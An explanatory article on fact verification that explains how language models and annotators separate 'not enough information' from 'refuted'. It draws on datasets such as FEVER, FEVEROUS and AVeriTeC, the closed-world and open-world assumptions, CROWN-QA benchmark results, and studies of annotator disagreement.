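# How language models tell missing evidence from contrary evidence in fact verification

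## What the three verdicts mean

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a body of text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Journalists have long done this by hand, and a single check takes hours or even days (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*). Software usually does it in two steps (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*). A retriever picks the most relevant documents out of a large collection. A verifier, now often a language model, then reads the statement and the documents together and returns a verdict. The verifier can confuse text that contradicts the statement with text that merely fails to confirm it.

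The *claim* is the single statement under test. The *evidence* is the text in front of the verifier, whether a person supplied it or a retriever found it. The verdict should rest on that text alone, whatever else the model picked up in training. There are three verdicts:

- *Supported*: the evidence establishes the claim.
- *Refuted*: the evidence establishes that the claim is false.
- *Not enough information* (NEI): the evidence establishes neither the claim nor its negation. Some datasets use "not enough evidence", "insufficient" or "not found" for the same verdict.

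### One claim, three pieces of evidence

Suppose a verifier checks an invented claim, "The museum opened in 1931", against one sentence of evidence at a time. If the sentence is "The museum first opened its doors in 1931", the verdict is supported. If it is "The museum first opened its doors in 1938", the verdict is refuted, because a museum opens for the first time only once. If it is "The museum stands on the north bank of the river", the verdict is not enough information (NEI).

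The claim stayed the same throughout and the verdict changed with the evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) make the point formally in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*: NEI is a property of the pair (c, E), where c is the claim and E the set of evidence, and not of the claim alone. Either E entails c, or E entails not-c, or E entails neither, and the last case is NEI. (An "NEI claim", strictly speaking, is shorthand for a claim together with evidence that fails to settle it.)

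Suppose that the museum really did open in 1931. The correct verdict against the sentence about the river bank is still NEI, and a model that answers "supported" because the year was in its training data gives the wrong verdict. If the 1938 in the second sentence is a misprint, the correct verdict against that sentence is still "refuted", even though the claim is true. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the system never assesses whether the evidence itself is reliable.

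A text can give a different year without refuting the claim. "The museum's new wing opened in 1938" concerns the right museum and gives an opening date, but it does not show whether the claim is true. Text that is about the claim's subject but does not settle the claim is near-miss evidence. It makes a far better test than the sentence about the river bank, which a verifier can reject simply because it contains no date. A source that does not mention the claimed fact does not refute the claim either, unless the source lists everything within its scope, as a complete register of the museums that opened in 1931 would.

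### Three datasets and their labels

Much of what researchers know about verifiers comes from three collections of labelled claims.

For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators take facts from Wikipedia sentences and alter many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. The resulting 185,445 claims are labeled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, using evidence from the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages.

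*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presented SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 claims that come from sentences in which one research article cites another. The evidence comes from a corpus of 5,183 abstracts, and each label (Supports, Refutes or NoInfo) applies to one claim paired with one abstract.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real-world claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators gathered evidence from the web as questions and answers, and chose among four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking.

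If the verifier receives both museum sentences, the one with 1931 and the one with 1938, the evidence entails both the claim and its negation, so none of the three verdicts fits. Real sources disagree like this often enough that AVeriTeC has a fourth label for such cases. The label also covers claims that are accurate but misleading. The guidelines give the example of a politician who "has never lost an election" but has only ever run unopposed. Such claims differ from the museum case because the evidence supports the claim as worded, and the objection is to what the claim leaves out.

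The datasets also differ in how much text an NEI label covers. FEVER's annotators were instructed to choose NEI when no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim. *SciFact-Open* (2022), which extends SciFact to a larger body of research, labels each pair of claim and abstract, and a pair is NEI if the abstract contains no evidence on the claim. The same claim can therefore be NEI for thousands of abstracts and supported by one.

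FEVER's version is hard to guarantee, because a person with two or three minutes per claim cannot read all of Wikipedia. Teams that competed on the dataset found sentences that the annotators had missed. In *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues report that volunteers reviewed such sentences for 618 claims. Using these sentences, the volunteers identified 87 claims labelled NEI that should have been labelled supported (44) or refuted (43). The organisers had favoured claims that many systems got wrong when choosing the sample, so 87 in 618 is not an estimate of the error rate in FEVER as a whole.

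NEI is the provisional verdict because a single new sentence can change it to support or refutation. If a text strictly entails a claim, adding more text cannot undo the entailment. But annotators use a looser standard than strict entailment. In FEVER, the standard is having "strong reason to believe" the claim based on the selected sentences alone, and in SciFact it is what a domain expert could reasonably judge to follow. Under these standards, later evidence can sometimes undermine a verdict of support or refutation too.

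Vladika and Matthes (2023), in *Scientific Fact-Checking*, point out another ambiguity in the third label. In SciFact, it means that no candidate abstract contains suitable evidence. In some other scientific datasets, it means that relevant evidence exists but implies or states that the question is open. In the museum example, the sentence about the river bank is the first kind, and a sentence like "No record of the opening date survives" would be the second. Both fit the definition of NEI. But a model could get the second kind right by spotting a stock phrase about missing records, and may still get the first kind wrong.

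Verdicts are simpler when a claim makes only one assertion, and the guidelines of all three datasets push annotators toward such claims. When the parts of a claim are too entangled to separate, AVeriTeC's rule is to label the whole claim refuted if one part is refuted and the other undecided, and NEI if one part is supported and the other undecided. The rule follows because a claim joined by "and" is true only if both parts are true. If the claim were "The museum opened in 1931 and charged no entrance fee", the 1938 sentence would refute the whole claim even though it doesn't mention fees. The verdict would be correct, but a reader who saw only the verdict might wrongly think the evidence also refuted the part about fees.

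### The match with natural language inference

The three verdicts have an older counterpart in natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a second sentence, the hypothesis, by its relation to a first, the premise. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The paper's examples for "Two dogs are running through a field" were "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017)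 extended the method to ten genres of speech and writing. Under its definitions, if the premise is true, the hypothesis is necessarily true (entailment), necessarily false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

When the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, entailment corresponds to supported, contradiction to refuted, and neutral to NEI.

The match brings a difficulty that NLI researchers met early. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences reporting that a boat sank, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. If both sentences describe the same event, they contradict each other; if there were two boats, the pair is neutral. A reader can't tell from the words alone which reading is correct. SNLI mostly avoids this ambiguity because both captions describe the scene in one photograph. A fact verifier has no photograph, so it has to work out whether the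 museum in the evidence is the museum in the claim before it can treat conflicting dates as a contradiction.

A larger difference is that NLI supplies the premise. A verifier may have to find its own evidence, as Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020) stress in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, and the claim does not always contain the words needed to find it. In the FEVER paper, Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". The sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes this claim without mentioning Fiji.

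Skill at one task also doesn't automatically transfer to the other. Thorne and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI FEVER claims with the correct evidence sentences, and it labelled 38.54% of them correctly, where guessing would get about a third. The same type of model got above 80% when trained on FEVER.

Retrieval can also cause a benchmark to mark a sound verdict wrong. Suppose the collection contains the 1938 sentence, but the retriever returns only the one about the river bank. A verifier that answers NEI has judged its evidence properly, but the benchmark will mark it wrong because the label in the dataset is refuted. Usmanova and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced retrieved evidence with the passages that annotators had marked. To test whether a model can tell missing evidence from contrary evidence, researchers therefore have to give it a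 fixed set of evidence and judge its verdict against that set.

### Three errors

A verifier with three verdicts can go wrong in six ways. Three of them matter most for the border between NEI and its neighbours.

A *false refutation* is a verdict of refuted where the correct label is NEI. The evidence might be that the museum stands by the river, or that its new wing opened in 1938, and the verifier rejects 1931 as the museum's opening year. A *false support* is a verdict of supported where the correct label is NEI. The evidence might be "The museum's architect won the commission in 1931", and the verifier treats the matching year as confirmation. A *missed refutation* is a verdict of NEI where the correct label is refuted. The evidence might be that the museum opened in 1938, and the verifier doesn't count it against the claim.

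A verdict of refuted justifies correcting the claim, while a verdict of not enough information (NEI) justifies only searching further or saying nothing. A verifier that confuses the two will correct claims that may be true, or let through false claims that it had the evidence to refute.

The confusion can also distort research findings. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a project that turns a language model's knowledge into encyclopedia articles and has a second model check them. The checker is instructed to answer "refuted" only when the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. According to the paper, a judge without this rule treats missing evidence as contradiction, which inflates the measured rate of false claims.

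### Precision, recall and F1

Counting errors takes a few standard measures. Suppose a verifier has judged 100 claims, each with fixed evidence, as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Correct label | Verdict: supported | Verdict: refuted | Verdict: NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 36 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Refuted | 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| NEI | 6 | 10 | 24 | 40 |

The bottom row has 10 false refutations and 6 false supports, and the row above it has 5 missed refutations. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 75%.

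*Precision* for a label is the share of the verifier's verdicts with that label that are correct. The verifier answered "refuted" 25 times and was right 15 times, so its precision for refuted is 15/25 = 0.60. *Recall* is the share of cases with that true label that the verifier labeled correctly. It labeled 15 of the 20 refuted cases correctly, so its recall for refuted is 15/20 = 0.75. False refutations lower precision for this label, and missed refutations lower recall.

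*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. For refuted it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.667. The same formula gives 0.878 for supported and 0.658 for NEI. *Macro-F1* is the ordinary average of the labels' F1 scores, here (0.878 + 0.667 + 0.658) / 3 = 0.734, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

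Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ greatly when some labels are much more common than others. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62.0% of the claims are refuted and 6.2% lack enough evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would have an accuracy of 62%. Its F1 would be about 0.77 for refuted and zero for the other three labels, so its macro-F1, the average of the four, would be about 0.19.

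## When missing evidence justifies a verdict of refuted

The sentence "The museum first opened its doors in 1938" refutes the claim of a 1931 opening only because a museum can open for the first time just once. Most refutations depend on an unstated premise like this. Evidence usually gives a different value for the same property (another year, birthplace or winner) rather than explicitly negating the claim, and the reader assumes that the property has only one value.

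Suppose property R of a thing x has the value a in the claim and b in the evidence. The evidence refutes the claim if both texts concern the same x, a and b really differ, and x can have only one value of R. The last condition holds for places of birth and dates of death, but not for occupations, languages and film roles, where evidence for b does not rule out a.

Qiu and colleagues define a verdict in terms of a claim c and evidence E, but the definition also needs the set K of background premises that the verifier may use. The evidence refutes the claim when E and K together entail not-c. Two annotators can read the same sentences, reason correctly and still reach different verdicts because one allowed a premise that the other did not.

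Thorne and colleagues let FEVER's annotators refute a claim with a sentence naming a different entity if only one entity could fit, as with a place of birth. The annotators and organisers later agreed on rules for some common cases. One job or film does not rule out others, so an article that introduces a person as an actor does not refute the claim that the person was a lawyer. To refute the claim that someone appeared in a film, an annotator needed evidence that the film came out before the person's birth, or at least a few years before their acting debut.

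The verdict on the claim "Shakira is Canadian" depends heavily on K when the evidence is "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer". In FEVER the verdict is NEI, because a person can hold two citizenships. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) chose refuted for the same pair in *FEVEROUS*, a later dataset of 87,026 claims with evidence from both the text and the tables of Wikipedia. They thought NEI was "forced and unnatural" here, and told annotators to refute a claim if, given the evidence, they would consider themselves misled by it. The AVeriTeC guidelines of Schlichtkrull and colleagues also permit refuted, but based on more evidence: Shakira's birthplace, citizenship and residence, and the lack of any link to Canada in a great deal of published information.

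Under the FEVEROUS test, annotators may assume that an encyclopedia article would mention a second nationality, which FEVER does not allow. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict then depends partly on what an annotator expects to find on a Wikipedia page, which varies between annotators. They limit the test to common perception. In one of their examples, the evidence is that a singer was diagnosed with diabetes at age ten, and the claim is that it was type 2. Someone with specialist knowledge would call the claim false, but the verdict is NEI because most readers lack that knowledge.

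A model that labels the Shakira pair "refuted" is correct on FEVEROUS but makes a false refutation on FEVER, even though it interprets the sentence the same way on both datasets.

### Claims with several parts

Under AVeriTeC's rule for claims joined by "and", a refuted part outweighs an undecided one. FEVEROUS has the same rule, and so do the instructions for a judge model in *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a method of checking claims through sub-questions. *VeriTrail* (2025) builds the rule into the names of its labels, "all parts are supported" and "at least one part is refuted". With "or" it is the supported part that settles the matter:

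| Part A | Part B | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | NEI | NEI | Supported |
| Refuted | NEI | Refuted | NEI |
| Supported | Refuted | Refuted | Supported |
| NEI | NEI | Usually NEI | Usually NEI |

*TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns a claim into a logical formula of this kind and computes the claim's verdict from the verdicts on its parts. When the system cannot parse the formula, it takes a majority vote over the parts. That is a mistake when the parts are joined by "and", since two supported parts would outvote a refuted one.

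The last row of the table has a "usually" because evidence can leave two parts of a claim undecided but rule out both being true. For example, the claim could be "The museum opened in 1931 and was free from its first day", and the evidence "Every museum that opened in the city before 1935 charged for entry from its first day". The museum may have opened in 1931 and charged, or opened in 1938 and been free, so neither part is refuted. But both parts cannot be true, so the evidence refutes the whole claim. A verifier that checks the parts separately and then combines the verdicts will answer NEI.

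Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, annotators judge a claim containing "because" on its causal link rather than its two components. The guidelines' example is "Alice has never lost an election because she always supports cheese subsidies". Evidence that Alice once lost an election would still refute this claim, but evidence that she never lost and always supported the subsidies would not support it.

Models are worse at rejecting a false claim when the evidence contradicts a less prominent part of it. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) built about 200 false claims for each of three scientific datasets, which cover clinical trial reports, tables and charts. The evidence directly supported each claim's main assertion but contradicted a less conspicuous one. Finding the contradiction often required combining two pieces of evidence. All eight commercial models in the main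 comparison rejected a smaller share of these claims than of the datasets' ordinary false claims. The drop ranged from 2.0 percentage points (GPT-5.4 on tables) to 26.7 (Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, from 87.3% to 60.6%).

Liu and colleagues then gave the models a list of the relevant facts, but this did not consistently help. Accuracy rose when they added intermediate conclusions drawn from those facts. The models seem to have more trouble combining facts than finding them. Instructing Gemini to list and check every part of a claim made it reject more false claims, but also more true ones.

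Other claims are true in some cases and false in others. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) discusses the AVeriTeC claim "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people in general but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. It therefore refutes the claim that masks generally cause hypoxia, but the qualification counts in the claim's favour if it means that they sometimes do. A panel of three language models still answered "refuted", with a mean confidence of 0.96, although they could have chosen AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence. A dataset with three labels has to specify which meaning of the claim is intended before anyone can choose a label.

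### Open and closed worlds

Parts of a claim can be negative. In the FEVEROUS guidelines, Aly and colleagues use a practice claim about a scientist who owned five sheep with black fleece and used them in none of her experiments. They split it into five pieces of information, all of which need evidence before the claim counts as supported. To establish the last piece, that she used the sheep in none of her experiments, the evidence must cover all her experiments and make no mention of the sheep, so a report on one experiment is not enough.

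Whether missing evidence counts against a claim depends on an assumption about the source. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything the source does not list is false, while under the *open-world assumption* it is unknown. People normally read a railway timetable as a closed world, so if it lists no train at 9:15, they conclude that there isn't one. They read a newspaper as an open world because most of what happens in a town never gets into the paper.

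*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) turns the choice into a procedure. The verifier first derives everything that follows from the stated facts and rules. A statement is true if it is among the results, and false if its negation is among the stated facts. The assumption matters only when neither holds, in which case the statement is unknown in an open world and false in a closed one. Under a third option, the *local closed-world assumption*, it is false only if the source is complete for that kind of fact.

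In one example, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it has passed its tests but contains nothing about approval. Given the same record, the claim "The service may go live" is unknown under an open-world assumption, which leaves anything unrecorded undecided, and false under a closed-world assumption, which treats anything unrecorded as false.

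(Liu and colleagues use the same terms for something else. Their closed-world verifier rejects every claim that lacks full support, and their open-world verifier accepts every claim that the evidence does not contradict. With only two verdicts, a rejection can mean either refuted or NEI, so their results do not show whether a model can tell these two apart.)

Neither assumption fits the web, where much goes unrecorded but some events would almost certainly have left a trace. The AVeriTeC guidelines handle this case by case. One claim was that the Reserve Bank of India had banned one banknote and introduced another. No source states that the bank did not announce this, so the annotator found out where the bank publishes its currency announcements and looked there for this one. Another claim was that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown. If the annotator could have searched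 the usual channels, finding no announcement would have refuted the claim. But those channels did not publish in English, so the verdict was NEI.

Suppose a search would find a record supporting a claim with probability d if the claim is true, and never if it is false. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 − d. Even odds fall to 1 to 100 if d is 0.99, but only to 1 to 2 if d is 0.5. If the source has complete coverage, d is 1 and finding nothing refutes the claim.

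Missing evidence can also support a claim. Another AVeriTeC claim is that the Covid-19 curfew was Kenya's first nationwide curfew since independence. A complete list of the country's nationwide curfews since independence would support this if it showed no earlier one. The annotators found no earlier curfew, but one could have gone unrecorded online, and the guidelines prescribe NEI.

### CROWN-QA

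Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give an exact condition for reading silence as a "no", and a benchmark, CROWN-QA, that tests whether models observe it. Let S(q) be the scope of the question q, and S(E) the scope that the evidence E covers. Given that nothing in E supports a "yes", the answer is "no" only if

1. E is complete for S(E), and
2. S(q) lies within S(E).

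Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

In their example, a model must decide whether any paper at a fictional conference, MLConf 2024, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles are the same in three cases, but the source of the list differs. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, both conditions hold and the answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the first condition fails and the answer is "unknown". If it is the official index of the main track, the list is complete, but the question also covers the other tracks, so the second condition fails and the answer is again "unknown".

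The conference-wide index refutes the claim "A paper at MLConf 2024 had 'calibrated retrieval' in its title" and supports the claim that no paper did. The main-track index would be enough if the claim concerned only the main track. A complete index is needed only to establish that no title contained the phrase, since a single matching title, even one found in the search results, would have shown that a paper used it.

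The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 matched pairs, generated from invented academic records, grant rules, lists of medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. Both members of a pair have the same question and listed facts, but only one has a source that is complete for the question. The other source is partial in half the pairs and complete for the wrong scope in the other half. Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and counted two kinds of error. *Over-closure* is answering "no" when the correct answer is "unknown", and *under-closure* is answering "unknown" when the correct answer is "no". For a positive claim, over-closure is a false refutation and under-closure is a missed refutation.

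The table gives the two rates as over-closure / under-closure, in per cent, for each of seven prompts:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| States the rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, "unknown" when uncertain | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
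| Rule, second look at the answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Asks for both scopes | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Both scopes, step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

Under the plain prompt, all three models erred mainly by answering "no". Gemma answered "no" for about three quarters of the sources that left the question open. Its under-closure rate was only 0.9%, mostly because it rarely answered "unknown". It got both members right in only 23.2% of pairs, compared with 42.8% for Qwen and 47.6% for Haiku.

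Min and colleagues conclude that prompts redistribute the errors without consistently removing them. This holds for the instruction to answer "unknown" when uncertain, which lowered over-closure and raised under-closure in every model compared with the rule alone. A second look at the answer moved Qwen strongly towards "unknown" and Gemma towards "no". But the conclusion is too pessimistic about the rule combined with step-by-step reasoning, which reduced both errors in Qwen and Haiku compared with the plain prompt. In Gemma, it cut over-closure by 51 points and raised under-closure by 4.

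Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models usually failed to infer from the kind of source that a list was partial. In 312 of the pairs, only the name of the source differs. For example, three titles come from "the master index" of a conference in one version and from its "highlights digest" in the other. With the rule and reasoning, the models answered correctly for 91.7% to 98.7% of the complete sources but only 6.7% to 22.1% of the partial ones. With the plain prompt, Gemma got none of the partial ones right. When the text stated the coverage ("this is the complete list", or a paraphrase), the models using the rule and reasoning got both versions right in 94.9% to 100% of the complete–partial pairs.

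The name "update bulletin", also used for partial sources, does not make it clear that a list is incomplete. The correct answers come from the program that generated the examples, and people inspected only a sample. But the models did badly on all four names for partial sources, including "highlights digest" and "briefing summary", so an unclear name is unlikely to explain the whole result. Results from the prompts that asked for both scopes support this conclusion. In the version without step-by-step reasoning, when a model's final answer was wrong, its first mistake was most often in describing what the evidence covered (45.4% to 72.0% of wrong answers, depending on the model).

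A second part of the benchmark consists of 533 sets of three contexts each, taken from the proceedings of language-technology conferences and from US drug labels. One drug-label question is whether the warnings section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model receives the whole section, a single subsection, or the label's "Highlights", which carry a notice that they do not contain all the information needed. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models answered correctly at least 85% of the time for each kind of drug-label context.

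Partial lists remained hard on the conference proceedings. With the same prompt, Haiku was right on 100% of the complete indexes, 98.1% of the indexes that covered only one of the two collections in question, and 27.8% of the partial lists. Gemma was right on 3.4% of the partial lists. Qwen did better, at 66.5%, but it was also the model most inclined to answer "unknown". When the prompt stated the rule and asked for no reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, even when a complete index settled the answer.

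These results are limited to matched pairs from synthetic worlds with simple lists. Two of the models have about 9 and 12 billion parameters, and the third is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the rates do not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. The models also choose only between "no" and "unknown". No source supports a "yes" or contains an explicit contradiction, so CROWN-QA does not test whether a model would confuse a source that gives no date with one that gives a conflicting date.

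Models sometimes err towards "unknown" rather than "no". Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models short sets of facts and rules, with a formal statement of which kinds of fact were complete, and asked for true, false or unknown. Where the prompt declared the relevant kind of fact complete, so that a missing fact counted as false, DeepSeek V4 Pro was right 62.2% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 4.5%. DeepSeek answered correctly whenever a missing fact counted as unknown, so its errors were all overly cautious. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right, which suggests that the questions were fair. In a version with several turns, the researchers replaced a declaration that everything was complete with a narrower one that still covered the fact in question. Mistral Small then withdrew a correct "false" in 78.7% of cases. Both the models and the format differ from CROWN-QA's, so it is unclear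 which explains the opposite tendency.

### What a labelling rule has to specify

The instruction "Choose refuted if the evidence contradicts the claim" leaves the annotator to decide what counts as a contradiction. A usable rule has to specify K, the premises that may be added to the evidence. K can include only incompatibilities that hold without exception, as in FEVER, or also what an ordinary reader would expect, as in FEVEROUS. Either choice works, but a study that trains a model under one rule and tests it under the other will count some differences between the rules as model errors. The rule also has to specify how to combine the verdicts on a claim's parts, how to check for parts that cannot be true together, and whether a general claim means "always", "usually" or "sometimes".

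When a source is silent about a claim, the sensible default is the open-world assumption, which treats the claim as unknown rather than false. An exception requires a source that is complete for a stated scope, and the annotator has to compare that scope with the claim's in time, place, population and property. The text that the verifier sees should include the statement of coverage. For the real documents in CROWN-QA, Min and colleagues excluded every item whose answer depended on hidden information about the source. If the rule also allows refutation because a record would be expected, annotators should write down where the record would have appeared and that they looked there, as in the banknote case. Some checking prompts forbid refuting any claim on the basis of silence, which is simpler but leaves unresolved the cases that a complete register would settle.

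Finally, the rule must specify a verdict for doubtful cases. AVeriTeC and FEVEROUS both prescribe NEI. In *VeriTrail*, annotators who are unsure whether the evidence is strong enough choose the side they lean towards and mark the verdict as uncertain. Using NEI helps prevent false refutations in the labels but misses some correct ones. Marking verdicts as uncertain lets researchers score a model with and without the doubtful cases.

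## Why human annotators disagree about the two labels

Annotators can follow the same precise rule and still give different labels. One annotator may miss a sentence, interpret a word more loosely than a colleague does, or infer something the evidence leaves unstated. Benchmarks score models against these labels, so some verdicts counted as model errors reflect annotator mistakes or defensible readings of the evidence.

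Researchers usually measure agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, (P − C)/(1 − C), where P is how often two judgments of the same item match and C is how often they would match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With three equally common labels, C is 1/3, so a kappa of 0.70 means two annotators picked at random agree on 80% of items.

### Agreement in natural language inference

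When Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, they considered a general rule for cases like the two reports of a sinking boat, but both possible rules gave unreasonable results. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, only universal statements can contradict anything. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event cannot be both.

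Having workers write captions for a single scene avoided the choice. Given "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker could assume the caption described the most prominent dog in the photo, probably the only one, and write a contradiction about that dog. Bowman and colleagues say this greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Four more workers then labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, giving each pair five labels including the original writer's. At least three of the five labels agreed on 98% of the pairs, and all five agreed on 58.3%. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. These figures probably make the labels look more reliable than they are, because the people who wrote the captions were trying to write clear examples of each relation.

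Annotators also agreed least about neutral in a dataset of deliberately ambiguous sentence pairs. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), four people judged whether each label could apply to each of 50 examples. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral.

In *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) blame disagreement on how datasets define the neutral label. Instructions describe neutral as "neither" or "might be correct", which covers two situations. In a *true neutral*, the annotator finds no strong reason for entailment or for contradiction. In a *conflicting neutral*, the annotator finds strong reasons for both. In one of their examples, the label depends on whether two people who are embracing face the same way, which they do only if one is hugging the other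 from behind.

No NLI dataset known to Nighojkar and colleagues records why annotators chose neutral, so they used agreement between annotators as a proxy. They counted neutral items with high agreement as true neutrals and those with low agreement as conflicting ones, then trained five small language models on several four-label schemes. The models consistently did worst when the fourth label was a catch-all for disagreement, and better when it separated high-agreement from low-agreement neutral items. This is good evidence against the catch-all label but weaker evidence for two senses of neutral, since annotators can also split over a neutral item because some see a contradiction and others see nothing decisive, even though none of them has strong reasons both ways.

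### One hundred labels per item

With only five labels per item, it is hard to tell real disagreement from one careless annotator. ChaosNLI (Nie et al., 2020) has 100 labels per item. Its MultiNLI portion contains 1,599 items on which exactly three of the original five annotators agreed, so these items are harder than average.

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, selected the 604 of these items on which no label got 60 or more votes, and counted a label as a candidate if it got at least 20. The candidates were entailment and neutral for 291 items, neutral and contradiction for 205, all three labels for 76, and entailment and contradiction for only 32. People were therefore divided between neutral and one other label on 82% of the items. The 205 items divided between neutral and contradiction correspond to disagreement between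 NEI and refuted.

Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 ChaosNLI items and 60 MultiNLI items with no majority label to find out why people disagreed. They identified ten reasons. The counts below are for the ChaosNLI items, some of which have more than one reason.

| Where the disagreement comes from | Reason | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the sentences | The inference is likely but not certain | 165 |
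| | A word is vague or has several meanings | 124 |
| | The premise implies something that it does not state | 24 |
| | Typing errors or fragments obscure the meaning | 22 |
| | The premise takes something for granted | 12 |
| Gaps in the guidelines | It is unclear whether both sentences concern the same thing or event | 75 |
| | The hypothesis is a question | 15 |
| | It is unclear what time the hypothesis refers to | 12 |
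| Annotators' habits | Annotators overlook a small added detail | 51 |
| | Shared wording makes the hypothesis look entailed | 8 |

Several of these reasons split annotators between neutral and contradiction. For the premise "What changed?" and the hypothesis "Nothing changed", 76 people chose neutral and 20 chose contradiction. The question presupposes that something changed but does not state it. In another item, the premise mentions that Nur Jahan's father was Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis states that her husband was. Neutral got 45 votes, contradiction 31 and entailment 24. The two sentences conflict only if just one of the men held the office, but both could have held it at different times. The same unstated assumption, that a property has only one value, determines whether evidence of a different birthplace or citizenship refutes a claim.

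The same split can also mean different things. In one example, a character says that something is absurd and Sir James nods; 63 people inferred that Sir James thinks so too, and 35 chose neutral. Each of them may have been somewhat unsure, and the vote roughly reflects how likely the inference is. When the answer depends on which time or person a sentence refers to, each annotator may be certain of their answer, and the vote only counts how many people chose each reading, so a 60–40 split need not mean a 60% probability.

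Near-unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct either. One premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The premise doesn't mention a report, so the strict answer is neutral, but 97 of 100 people chose entailment. Adding annotators reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but not of a habit that nearly everyone shares.

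### What NEI means in FEVER

FEVER's annotators had to find the evidence as well as judge it. Their screen showed the introduction of the Wikipedia page about the claim's main subject, and they could open the introductions of linked pages or add any other page. They marked each sentence, or combination of sentences, that supported or refuted the claim. Under the guidelines, annotators who reached the end of the page without finding any evidence had to press "Skip" and select "Not enough information".

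Thorne and colleagues define NEI ("not enough info") as the label for claims that Wikipedia as a whole can neither support nor refute, but the label may mean only that one annotator found no evidence in a few minutes.

In one of three checks on the labels, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label the same 7,506 claims, which gave a kappa of 0.68. That is close to the overall 0.70 for SNLI, an easier task. They do not break the figure down by label, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement was between refuted and NEI.

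For 1% of the data, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched the whole of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. The ordinary annotators had found 72% of this evidence. Many of the sentences they missed were redundant, so this does not mean that 28% of the labels are wrong. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of films. But if Wikipedia contains only one sentence that refutes a claim, an annotator who misses it will label the claim NEI.

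Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves and found four wrong labels, or 1.8%. More often, the label was right but the selected sentences did not establish it. They responded by asking annotators to be cautious, which moves doubtful refutations into Not Enough Info (NEI).

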